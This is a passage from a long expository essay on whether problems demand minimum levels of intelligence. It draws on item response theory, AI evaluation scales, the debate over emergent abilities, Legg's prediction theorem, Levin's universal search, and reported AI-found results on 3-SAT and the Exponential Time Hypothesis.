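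Legg and Hutter deliberately leave resources out of their definition. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The computer scientist Pei Wang disagrees. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang defines an intelligent system as one that can work with too little knowledge and too few resources. Wang thinks a system needs only computation if it already has a reliable method and enough time to run it. On this view, multiplying two large numbers takes no intelligence, but a system needs intelligence to decide what to try when no known method will finish in time.

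Wang also argues that a system with limited resources need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. So even if computational universality implies that a reasoner with unlimited time would succeed, a real reasoner, with habits suited to a short life and a small memory, might not make good use of a thousand years.

### The chance of solving a harder problem

Psychologists have a more practical model, called item response theory, which they use to design and score tests. It places people and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

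P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When they are equal, the chance is one half. Each extra point of difficulty divides the odds of success by e:

| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −2 | 88% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in 485 million |

This S-shaped curve is called a logistic curve. It falls towards zero without ever reaching it, so in this model no question has a minimum level. A person's "ability" is defined as the difficulty at which their chance of success is 50%, though testers could have chosen another percentage. Someone with an ability of 10 has a 99% chance on questions of difficulty 5.4 and a 1% chance on questions of difficulty 14.6. The ability a problem "needs" therefore depends on how likely success has to be.

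The model doesn't prove that minimum levels are absent, because its curve is partly an assumption. Test designers usually remove questions that nobody answers correctly, since those don't help tell people apart. A question that was impossible below a certain level might therefore never appear in the data. More elaborate versions of the model account for guessing by adding a lower limit to the chance of a correct answer, which is 25% for a question with four options.

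A 1% chance of solving a problem, for people of a given ability, can also mean two things. Each of them might succeed once in a hundred tries, or one person in a hundred might succeed every time while the rest never do. A test that people take once gives the same result in both cases, but extra time and repeated attempts would help everyone in the first case and nobody in the second.

### Measuring the abilities of AI models

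Ability estimates from item response theory depend on which people or machines took the test, which is a problem in AI because new models appear every few months. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating what each question demands of a solver. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, of which 11 cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests on every scale, from 0 to "5 or more", and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

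The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate at each demand level, leaving out questions that demanded more on another scale. They fitted a logistic curve to the points. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

An earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) works through the curve for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on knowledge of natural science. The model's estimated ability is 4.3. It answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, the score would drop below 40%, while the estimated ability would still be 4.3.

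The scales also help explain results that seem to conflict, because a rise of a few levels in demand is enough to make a model that almost always succeeds fail most of the time. One fairly small reasoning model got 90.5% on a set of school word problems and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities lie between 4.2 and 4.5. The school problems typically demand level 2 or less in reasoning, while the olympiad problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

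Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor using only the ratings correctly identified which was which about 84% of the time, and 75% of the time when the questions came from a test that was new to it. Guessing would give 50%. So difficulty is partly a property of the problem, which supports the idea of degrees. But the data don't extend far above the models' abilities. Few of the questions are at level 5 or above, and to fit the curves the researchers added an artificial point with no successes at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. The high-difficulty end of each curve therefore can't show whether a model is unable to solve very hard problems or just unlikely to.

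The levels are also meant to indicate what share of people could answer a question. As a rule of thumb, this should be about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against people's results on school assessments and reasoning tests. Those people weren't representative of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how the whole population would do.

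They found that one level is a bigger step on some scales than on others. Moving up one level cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for task length, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but barely changes it for comprehension. Four levels of knowledge therefore reduce the share by a factor of about 700, and four levels of task length by a factor of about a million. These numbers are rough. When the researchers had language models predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one reasoning test and by 12 to 16 on an international school assessment.

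Even exact numbers would measure only how rare success is, which doesn't establish what success requires. For example, few people can answer a question about an obscure branch of chemistry, mostly because few have studied it.

### Whether sudden jumps are real

A smooth rise in ability can look like a jump if the scoring is strict. Suppose that an answer takes ten steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-step success rate multiplied by itself ten times:

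| Per-step success rate | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Solvers with a rate of 0.5 or 0.6 have most of what the task requires, but an observer who sees only final answers would think they lacked the ability altogether. A solver with a rate of 0.5 gets a full answer about once in a thousand attempts. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that putting ten easy sums into one question and marking it all or nothing makes the question much harder without requiring better arithmetic. Still, the rise from 0.1% to 35% matters to anyone who needs the whole answer.

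This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the dispute to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. Wei's group listed 137 examples. In one, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), models seemed unable to do modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) until their training used about 10^22 calculations, after which their accuracy began to climb quickly.

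In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that such jumps came from the choice of score. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, accuracy can jump while the probability the model assigns to that answer rises smoothly. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that many tests likewise turn a continuous underlying score into a pass or fail, so a model that improves steadily seems to gain the ability all at once when it reaches the pass mark.

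Some later cases fit this explanation well. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that 19 models scored almost nothing on a set of multi-step problems until training reached about 2 × 10^25 calculations, after which scores rose sharply. Some of these problems ended in simple division, which even weak models can do, so the low scores probably came from errors building up over the steps. Researchers have also developed finer measures, such as PassUntil, in which a model keeps trying until it succeeds. This can reveal success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), such measures let researchers predict a large model's chance of solving a problem from the results of small models.

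But other jumps remain when the scoring is smooth. A group led by Zhengxiao Du compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, and proposed calling an ability emergent if it appears only in models with low enough loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes this as a reason to think that some such jumps are illusions, but not all. The evidence available by November 2026 pointed the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in networks' internal workings while training a single model. Nobody yet has a general way to tell which changes in behaviour come from a new internal mechanism.

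*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains jumps in ability as partly gradual and partly sudden. Researchers usually train one model of each size. When they train several that differ only in their random starting point, some acquire an ability and others of the same size don't. The share that acquire it changes gradually as size increases. Suppose one in twenty small models learns a task and nineteen in twenty large models do. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump and conclude that the small size is below the minimum, although some models of that size can do the task.

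The jumps that remain after these checks usually involve one ability at a time and occur in models of different sizes. The Korean problems needed about 2,000 times as much training as modular arithmetic, though in different families of models. This looks more like networks learning a series of particular methods, some of them suddenly, than like the single jump Deutsch describes, at which they would become able to solve everything.

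### Whether a single scale can rank all minds

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single scale for ranking solvers by intelligence. They accept that general intelligence is a matter of degree, but see no non-arbitrary way to decide how much each of the many possible goals and environments should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable formula might give a very different number. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is far better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and sometimes makes mistakes that few people would make. If they are right, neither one silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

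Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*: calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks it will face, how often it will face each one, and what resources it will have.

The objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, which includes every computable environment and weights each by program length, because program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But even a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

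Problems could have minimum levels even if intelligence had no single scale. A problem could demand at least level 4 in logic and level 2 in knowledge, as the ADeLe ratings suggest. A solver with level 5 knowledge and level 2 logic would then usually fail, however high its average. Each minimum would apply to a particular ability rather than to intelligence in general. These minimums would be harder to find if strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another, as good notes can make up for a poor memory.

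Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turn the disagreement into something that researchers can measure. They separate how much a solver can do from how evenly it does it. As in ADeLe, they plot the success rate ψ(*h*) at each difficulty *h*. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. They then calculate

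spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

where *M* is the area under the curve of *h* × ψ(*h*), which gives more weight to successes on hard problems. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

For example, if problems range in difficulty from 0 to 10, a solver that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above it has a capability of 5 and an *M* of 12.5. Its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. A solver that solves half of the problems at every difficulty also has a capability of 5, but its *M* is 25. Its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

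If every solver were like the first, a single scale would work perfectly. Anyone who solved a problem would solve every easier one, a more capable solver would solve everything a less capable one did, and each problem's difficulty would be the minimum capability needed to solve it. If solvers were like the second, we could infer little from their capability about which problems they could solve.

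Real solvers fall in between. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use an adjusted measure of generality that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 usually means that success is unrelated to difficulty. It averaged 0.31 for 496 people solving mazes and 0.45 for 48 people continuing series of letters. About 13% of the maze solvers did worse on the easier mazes. Two simple programs did very well on the letter series overall but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones that followed a different kind of pattern. More capable people were no less general than others in either test.

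This is a good reply to the claim that a single scale must be meaningless, but it still requires someone to decide which problems are harder. In a test of programs that classify flowers, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program ranked as the most general. The results for people also come from one kind of puzzle at a time, so they don't show that a single scale would work across all of a person's abilities.

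### Predictions about a harder problem

Both views predict that stronger solvers will do better on a timed test. They differ on what happens when the time limit is removed, which the degree models barely address. Item response curves usually describe success under fixed conditions, and Legg and Hutter's formula does not include thinking time.

| When a general reasoner meets a harder problem | If intelligence comes in degrees | If generality works like computational universality |
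|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in a fixed time | Falls as the problem gets harder | Also falls, because the problem takes longer |
| Effect of unlimited time and memory | May help, but a weaker solver can still do worse | Any solvable problem gets solved |
| Effect of more capability | Raises the chance of success | Only shortens the time needed |
| Minimum levels above the start of general reasoning | Possible, but the models don't require them | None |
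| Jumps | Can happen for particular abilities, or because of scoring | One, where general reasoning begins |

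## What theory says about the least a solver must contain

The degree models leave open whether a weaker solver with unlimited time could still fail where a stronger one succeeds. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that this can happen when the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. A program able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex, even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

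### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In Legg's set-up, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It can run for as long as it needs but must always give an answer. It learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Legg considers only sequences that a program can generate, and he measures the complexity of both sequences and predictors by the length of the shortest program that computes them (Kolmogorov complexity).

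The proof has three steps:

1. Take any predictor. Run it before the sequence has begun and write down the opposite of its guess. Run it on that one bit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue forever. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong.
2. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines of code that run it and reverse its output. If those lines take *c* bits, the sequence is at most *c* bits more complex than the predictor.
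3. Suppose that the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn the sequence from step 1, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. By step 2, the predictor's own complexity is then above *n* − *c*.

The value of *c* is the same for every predictor, so it hardly matters when *n* is large.

For example, a predictor that copies the previous bit, and guesses 0 when there is nothing to copy, gets every bit of 101010… wrong, though a child could continue that sequence. A predictor that copies the bit two places back can learn that sequence but gets every bit of 11001100… wrong. One that copies the bit four places back can learn both but fails in the same way on 1111000011110000…. Each improved predictor still fails on a sequence only slightly more complex than the last.

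Random guessing doesn't get around the problem. A program can estimate whether the predictor is more likely to guess 0 or 1 and then write the other, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's ideal method, which weights every possible program by its length, learns every sequence that a program can generate, but no program can carry it out exactly.

Legg also proves that a predictor needs hardly more than *n* bits. Suppose *h* of the programs of up to *n* bits generate endless sequences, while the rest stop or get stuck. To predict the next bit after *k* bits, a predictor that contains the number *h* can run all these programs in parallel until *h* of them have produced *k* + 1 bits. It then picks one of those *h* that matches the data so far and outputs that program's next bit. Once *k* is large enough, only the endless programs produce *k* + 1 bits,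 and every wrong one has already failed to match.

Without *h*, the predictor would have to decide how long to wait for a program that had stopped producing output. Because of the halting problem, it has no general way to tell a slow program from a stuck one. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs of up to *n* bits, so *h* fits into *n* + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂ *n* bits to mark where the number ends. For *n* = 1,000, this is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

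This limit is absolute and applies to weaker solvers but not to stronger ones, so it sets a minimum level. It doesn't conflict with computational universality, because a short universal program can run a longer predictor that somebody gives it. But the short program can't, on its own, produce a predictor that learns more than the program's length allows.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem concerns whole classes of sequences, and a trivial predictor can handle some very complex sequences in those classes. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million bits. A predictor that always outputs 0 gets about half the tosses wrong and then never makes another mistake. So we can't infer how complex a solver must be from the complexity of the problem.

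Legg does find single sequences that require a predictor of some minimum length. For every *n* there is a sequence of complexity about *n* that no predictor much shorter than *n* bits can learn. But these sequences take extremely long to generate. One small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the *k*th bit within 2^*k* steps. After seeing *k* bits, this predictor runs every program of up to *k* bits for 2^(*k*+1) steps and uses the first one, in a fixed order, that matches. By the 100th bit, the time limit is more than 10^30 steps, which allows any sequence a real computer could generate.

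Unlimited time therefore almost removes the minimum for the sequences anyone is likely to meet. But the small predictor would be useless in practice, because after only 50 bits it needs about 5 × 10^30 steps for its next guess, which would take 160 trillion years at a billion steps a second. If running time counts towards complexity, there is a minimum again, because reversing a bit takes almost no time and so the proof still works. A weak predictor therefore faces a practical limit on ordinary sequences and an absolute limit only on sequences that nobody could generate.

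Legg's measure also counts everything a system contains, whether or not we would call it intelligence, so a program padded with a million random bits is complex even though it may predict nothing. A system with too few bits can get more from a teacher, a library or a tool, as long as the source contains something the system couldn't have computed for itself. Two short programs that exchange messages amount to one short program, so they can't teach each other past the limit. The reader in the library has plenty of bits, because a shelf of textbooks contains many millions of them, far more than the equations of general relativity.

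### Universal search

A very different result holds for problems in which the solver receives an input and must find an answer that a program can check quickly, such as a proof of limited length. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the mathematician Leonid Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, apart from a small added term.

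Levin's method, now known as universal search, goes through programs that might produce the answer and gives the shorter ones more time. In round *k*, it runs each program of *L* bits for 2^(*k*−*L*) steps and checks whatever comes out. If nothing passes, it starts another round with every time limit doubled. The limits are necessary because the first program that never stopped would otherwise hold up all the rest. If some program of *L* bits can produce a correct answer and check it in *t* steps, the whole search takes about

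2^*L* × *t*

steps, give or take a small constant factor. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps turns up after about a billion steps.

The search program is short and contains no mathematics or physics beyond the checker it is given. It will still solve any problem that some program can solve, if the answers can be checked. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that such a solver could prove a theorem by trying every possible proof, without having learned any mathematics. With a checker and unlimited time, a solver therefore needs to contain very little, the minimum is the same for every problem, and any further knowledge only makes the solver faster.

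Universal search also gives a way to measure how hard a single problem is. Levin's 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* adds the length of a solving program to the logarithm of its running time, and takes the smallest total that any program achieves. This measure applies even to finding one short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas computer scientists usually measure the difficulty of whole families of problems. Hernández-Orallo's *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2018) similarly defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find and verify an acceptable solution. A high value on either measure means a long search, but it doesn't set a minimum level of intelligence, since anyone who can follow the search will eventually finish it.

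### Why a checker makes the difference

Legg's theorem and universal search are consistent because universal search can keep running until the checker accepts an answer. A predictor has to predict every bit in turn, and nothing ever confirms that it has found the right rule. It can discard rules that make mistakes, but infinitely many rules always fit the bits so far, including a useless one that lists those bits and adds a 0. The correct rule may also be so slow that it hasn't produced its next bit when the predictor has to answer.

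Universal search needs a way to check candidate programs, and searching for a proof won't always provide one for Legg's powerful predictors, which can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Legg shows that for any consistent formal system of mathematics rich enough to express such claims, there is a value of *n* beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular program has this ability. He estimates this value at around 1,000 for reasonable systems. Programs with the ability exist above it, but a search that required a proof would never accept one.

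Scientific theories are only partly checkable. Scientists must reject a theory of gravity that gets Mercury's orbit wrong, but one that gets it right may still fail elsewhere. People can also make mistakes when checking, as Einstein and Grossmann did in 1913, and a search that relied on a faulty test would reject the right answer every time. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that in most real problems the solver must also learn from experience, for example about what counts as a good answer, and their theorems don't cover this learning.

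### How concepts change the cost

Universal search takes the same form for everyone, but *L* depends on what the solver already knows. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, calls the cost of finding a solution its conceptual jump size, which is

*T* / *P*

where *T* is the time needed to test the solution and *P* is the probability that the solver gave it beforehand. A solution that the solver can describe in *L* bits has a probability of about 2^(−*L*), so this is Levin's formula again. It is an upper limit, since the solver may come across a better solution first. At a billion trials a second, the times are:

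| Length of the solution in bits | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second |
| 60 | 37 years |
| 90 | 39 billion years |

Better concepts shorten the description. Suppose a solution is a sequence of ten operations, each chosen from a stock of 64. There are 64^10 possibilities, or 60 bits, so the search takes 37 years. Now suppose a second solver already knows five useful pairs of operations and can use each pair as a single operation. Its stock has grown to 69, but if the solution is made of those pairs, it needs only five choices. That leaves about 1.6 billion possibilities, and the search takes less than two seconds. Similarly, a mathematician who knows the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, can apply it in one step without proving it again.

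Concepts can also slow a solver down. On a problem where the five pairs don't help, the second solver must search 69^10 possibilities and takes about twice as long as the first.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) describes the jump as growing exponentially with the information that a new concept adds to the solver's existing concepts. Achille and Soatto prove a similar result about speed. Knowledge that shortens the solution by Δ bits makes the search 2^Δ times faster, so a 10-bit hint makes it about 1,000 times faster. Conversely, a solver 1,000 times faster than blind search must contain about 10 bits of information about the solution. A deadline therefore sets a minimum amount of information that the solver must contain, even when answers can be checked. To find a 90-bit solution within 37 years at a billion trials a second, a solver must start with about 30 bits of information about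 it.

Achille and Soatto show that if old and new problems come independently from the same source, the old ones can save at most as many bits as it takes to describe that source. This is because the old problems provide information about the new ones only through what they reveal about the source.

The same arithmetic applies to the library. The earlier guess of 10^34 candidates for the equations of general relativity is equivalent to about 113 bits. If testing one candidate takes a month, a thousand years allows 12,000 tests, which covers a little under 14 bits. The reader's knowledge and concepts would have to supply the other 99. At that rate, Einstein's eight years allowed about 96 tests, which covers almost 7 bits, so a thousand years covers only about 7 bits more than eight years does. If the equations were 7 bits longer for a reader than for Einstein, that reader would need about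 a thousand years, and if they were 20 bits longer, about eight million. These figures are only an illustration, since physicists don't work through lists of formulas, but they show how a modest difference in concepts can matter more than a great deal of time.

It is unclear whether people differ that much. Levin suspects that human brains have an efficient built-in language for guessing, since brains that evolved for life in trees can prove theorems. He also thinks people mostly agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, which suggests that their languages are similar, though he calls this "just a feeling". Even if he is right, small differences could matter, because every wasted bit doubles the search. If one person describes an idea in 100 bits and another needs 110, the second would take about a thousand times as long to find it.

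### Learning concepts one at a time

A solver doesn't have to find the whole solution at once, though. If a 90-bit solution consists of three 30-bit concepts, and the solver can tell when it has found each one, the search takes three seconds instead of 39 billion years. Solomonoff held this view from the start. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his 1950s work "An Inductive Inference Machine" already stressed training sequences, in which solutions to earlier problems help with more complex ones.

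Learning in stages also narrows the gap between solvers. Suppose a weaker solver needs 33 bits for each of the three concepts. If it can recognise each concept when it finds it, it takes 24 seconds, eight times as long as the stronger solver. If it has to find all three before it can check anything, it needs 99 bits and takes 512 times as long as the stronger solver would under the same condition.

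*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) calculates how much such intermediate signs can shorten a search. In its example, a solver makes 100 choices between two options, and only one of the 2^100 paths leads to the solution. At a billion steps a second, a blind search would take about 40 trillion years. Suppose that after 50 choices, 1,000 of the partial paths carry a visible clue, and one of these leads to the solution. A solver that first finds all the clues and then searches beyond each of them needs at most about 1,001 × 2^51 steps, or 71 years. The paper gives a general algorithm that divides its effort among many starting points in this way. In the best case, *q* well-placed starting points reduce a search of *T* steps to roughly *q* times the *q*th root of *T*.

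Misleading clues reduce this advantage. With a billion clues instead of 1,000, the same search would take 71 million years. Orseau and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of slowdown in general. If the solution is equally likely to lie anywhere within a certain distance of the clues, the average work grows in proportion to the number of clues.

A program can sometimes find the intermediate stages itself. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, built a version of the algorithm that groups the positions it has reached into clusters, which might correspond to the rooms of a maze. It puts more effort into clusters it has only begun to explore. Another version favours positions that are closer to the goal according to a trained estimate. Both needed much less search during training than similar methods without these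 signals. This weakens the case for a fixed practical limit, at least for puzzles in which the program is told what each move does and when it has won.

Discovery is harder to divide into easier steps. Solomonoff describes how a trainer can design a training sequence by splitting the known solution to a hard problem into simpler functions and setting an easier problem for each one. Nobody could have done this for general relativity in 1907, because nobody had the solution. Even when trainers know the solution, Solomonoff expects it to contain some leaps that they won't know how to break down. For these, he suggests giving the machine hints or, if that fails, programming the missing functions into it directly.

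A solver working alone has neither option, and its total time depends mostly on its largest single jump. If a solution takes two jumps of 15 bits and one of 60, the 60-bit jump takes nearly all of the 37 years. If that jump is 90 bits for a weaker solver, that solver will not finish in any realistic time, no matter how quickly it makes the other two.

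## Problems that grow without limit

General relativity has a fixed length, so searching for it takes a fixed amount of computation, however large. But a problem class has no largest member, so any solver that needs more time for larger members will eventually meet one it can't finish. We can't infer much about the solver's intelligence from that failure until we know why the larger members take longer.

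### Longer solutions and larger searches

In the Towers of Hanoi, the solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk, but every move stays easy to find. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, returning to the first peg after the last. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

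Other problems have short solutions hidden among a great many possibilities. The best-known example is 3-SAT, which *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, explains with switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. For example, the rule "A on, B on or C off" excludes only the settings in which A and B are off and C is on, which are an eighth of the total. But a few hundred rules that exclude different eighths may leave a single setting, or none.

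Checking one setting is quick, but every extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about 1,000, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The answer stays short, since the positions of 100 switches fit on one line, so its length doesn't force anyone to search for a long time. Researchers have in fact found much better methods than trying everything. Before October 2026, the best one for the hardest cases took about 1.307^*n* steps for *n* switches, ignoring smaller factors. At a billion steps a second, the two methods compare as follows:

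| Switches | Trying every setting | Best method before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | Under a millisecond |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 5 × 10^43 years | 6 million years |

A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only 10 more switches by trying every setting, and about 26 more by the better method. For 100 switches, changing to the better method gives the same speedup as using a computer 3 × 10^18 times faster.

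These times are for the worst cases. Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, notes that programs often solve such problems very quickly in practice, although some real-world problems still take exponential time.

3-SAT matters beyond switches because it is NP-complete, which means that anyone with a polynomial-time method for it could turn that method into one for every problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time. One such problem is whether a traveller can visit a set of cities within a given distance. P versus NP is the question of whether a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT exists. If none exists, neither strong nor weak solvers will be able to solve large enough instances of these problems, so the problems, like the halting problem, set no minimum level of intelligence. If a fast method does exist but is hard to find, a solver that can find it will solve problems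 that others can't finish.

### A cost that a new idea removed

Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed that 3-SAT would always take exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed this in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow states it precisely in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, as the claim that for some number *c* above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. The method that takes 1.307^*n* steps has a *c* of about 0.386. Under the hypothesis, researchers could still find methods with a lower *c*, but not lower than some fixed number above zero.

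The evidence for the hypothesis was mostly that people had tried and failed to find faster methods. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than 50 years of work, the best methods for NP-complete problems still took exponential time in the worst case and barely improved on brute force. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had refuted the hypothesis. For *n* switches, the model's method takes about

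2^(*C* × *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is a constant, multiplied by a fixed power of the number of switches and rules. The exponent still grows, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. If *C* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 66% of *n* when *n* is 2^100 and 13% when *n* is 2^10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The method also works for rules that name more than three switches, as long as there is a fixed maximum. OpenAI published a version of the proof, with a slightly weaker bound, that the proof-checking program Lean had verified.

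Another company's model found a similar method at about the same time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or about ten million words by the usual rule of thumb. At 1,000 words a day, a person would need almost 29 years to write that much. A reader with a thousand years would have time to do so, but might still not find the idea.

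People could follow the idea once it existed. Impagliazzo, who helped to check OpenAI's result, called the first version he received completely unreadable, but two days after the announcement Fortnow listed simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali in a post. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof a month later. They used ChatGPT extensively but say that the main ideas were their own.

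This is good evidence that understanding the method takes less ability than finding it, but weaker evidence that finding it took more ability than people have. Mazor and Pass had the valuable hint that a proof existed, whereas researchers who believed the hypothesis had little reason to spend years looking for a method that it ruled out.

OpenAI's method offers no practical gain. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the method's details that it is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever store an input large enough to benefit. The earlier method remains far better for any list of rules anyone could write down.

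The refutation also doesn't provide a faster way to find the traveller's shortest route. The best methods still take roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities, as the 1962 method does. Translating the route problem into 3-SAT requires so many switches that the gain disappears. The refutation doesn't settle P versus NP either, because the new running time is still far above polynomial.

It does change how much a long record of failure should count. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, gives two main reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast method for an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. The post calls the first reason "not mathematical evidence" and finds the second more convincing, though still not a proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was supported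 by a similar record of failure and was false. By contrast, the proof that the Towers of Hanoi needs 2^*n* − 1 moves doesn't depend on anyone's failure to find a shorter solution, so no discovery can overturn it.

A new idea can also replace a search in pure mathematics. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes the problem of colouring every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that this takes at least four colours and at most seven. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs at least five. When Gasarch heard in October 2026 that OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed that a clever search had found a larger arrangement. Instead, the proof shows that any correct colouring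 with five colours would imply another with a certain kind of regularity, and then that no such regular colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings since at least 1981, but nobody had used them to rule out irregular ones.

Such successes don't show that most searches have a shortcut. The colouring proof was part of a collection of solutions to 372 open problems, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

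### A model in which weaker minds get stuck

The number of moves in a puzzle is the same for everybody, but the time that people spend working out each step is not. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has proposed a simple model in which this difference produces a threshold. A task consists of *n* subtasks, which the mind must do one after another. For each subtask it knows *Q* approaches, and it always uses the fastest. An approach takes at least one unit of time, and the chance that it takes longer than *x* units is

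P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−α)

When α is small, many approaches are extremely slow. With α = 0.1, half of them take more than 1,024 units and a tenth take more than ten billion.

A subtask takes longer than *x* only if every approach does. If the approaches are independent, the chance of this is *x*^(−α) multiplied by itself *Q* times, or *x*^(−α*Q*). The average time is the chance that the subtask is still unfinished, added up over all times. That chance is 1 for the first unit and *x*^(−α*Q*) afterwards, so

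mean time = 1 + ∫₁^∞ *x*^(−α*Q*) d*x* = α*Q* / (α*Q* − 1)

if α*Q* is greater than 1. If α*Q* is 1 or less, the integral has no finite value and the mean is infinite. With α = 0.1, the critical value of *Q* is therefore 10:

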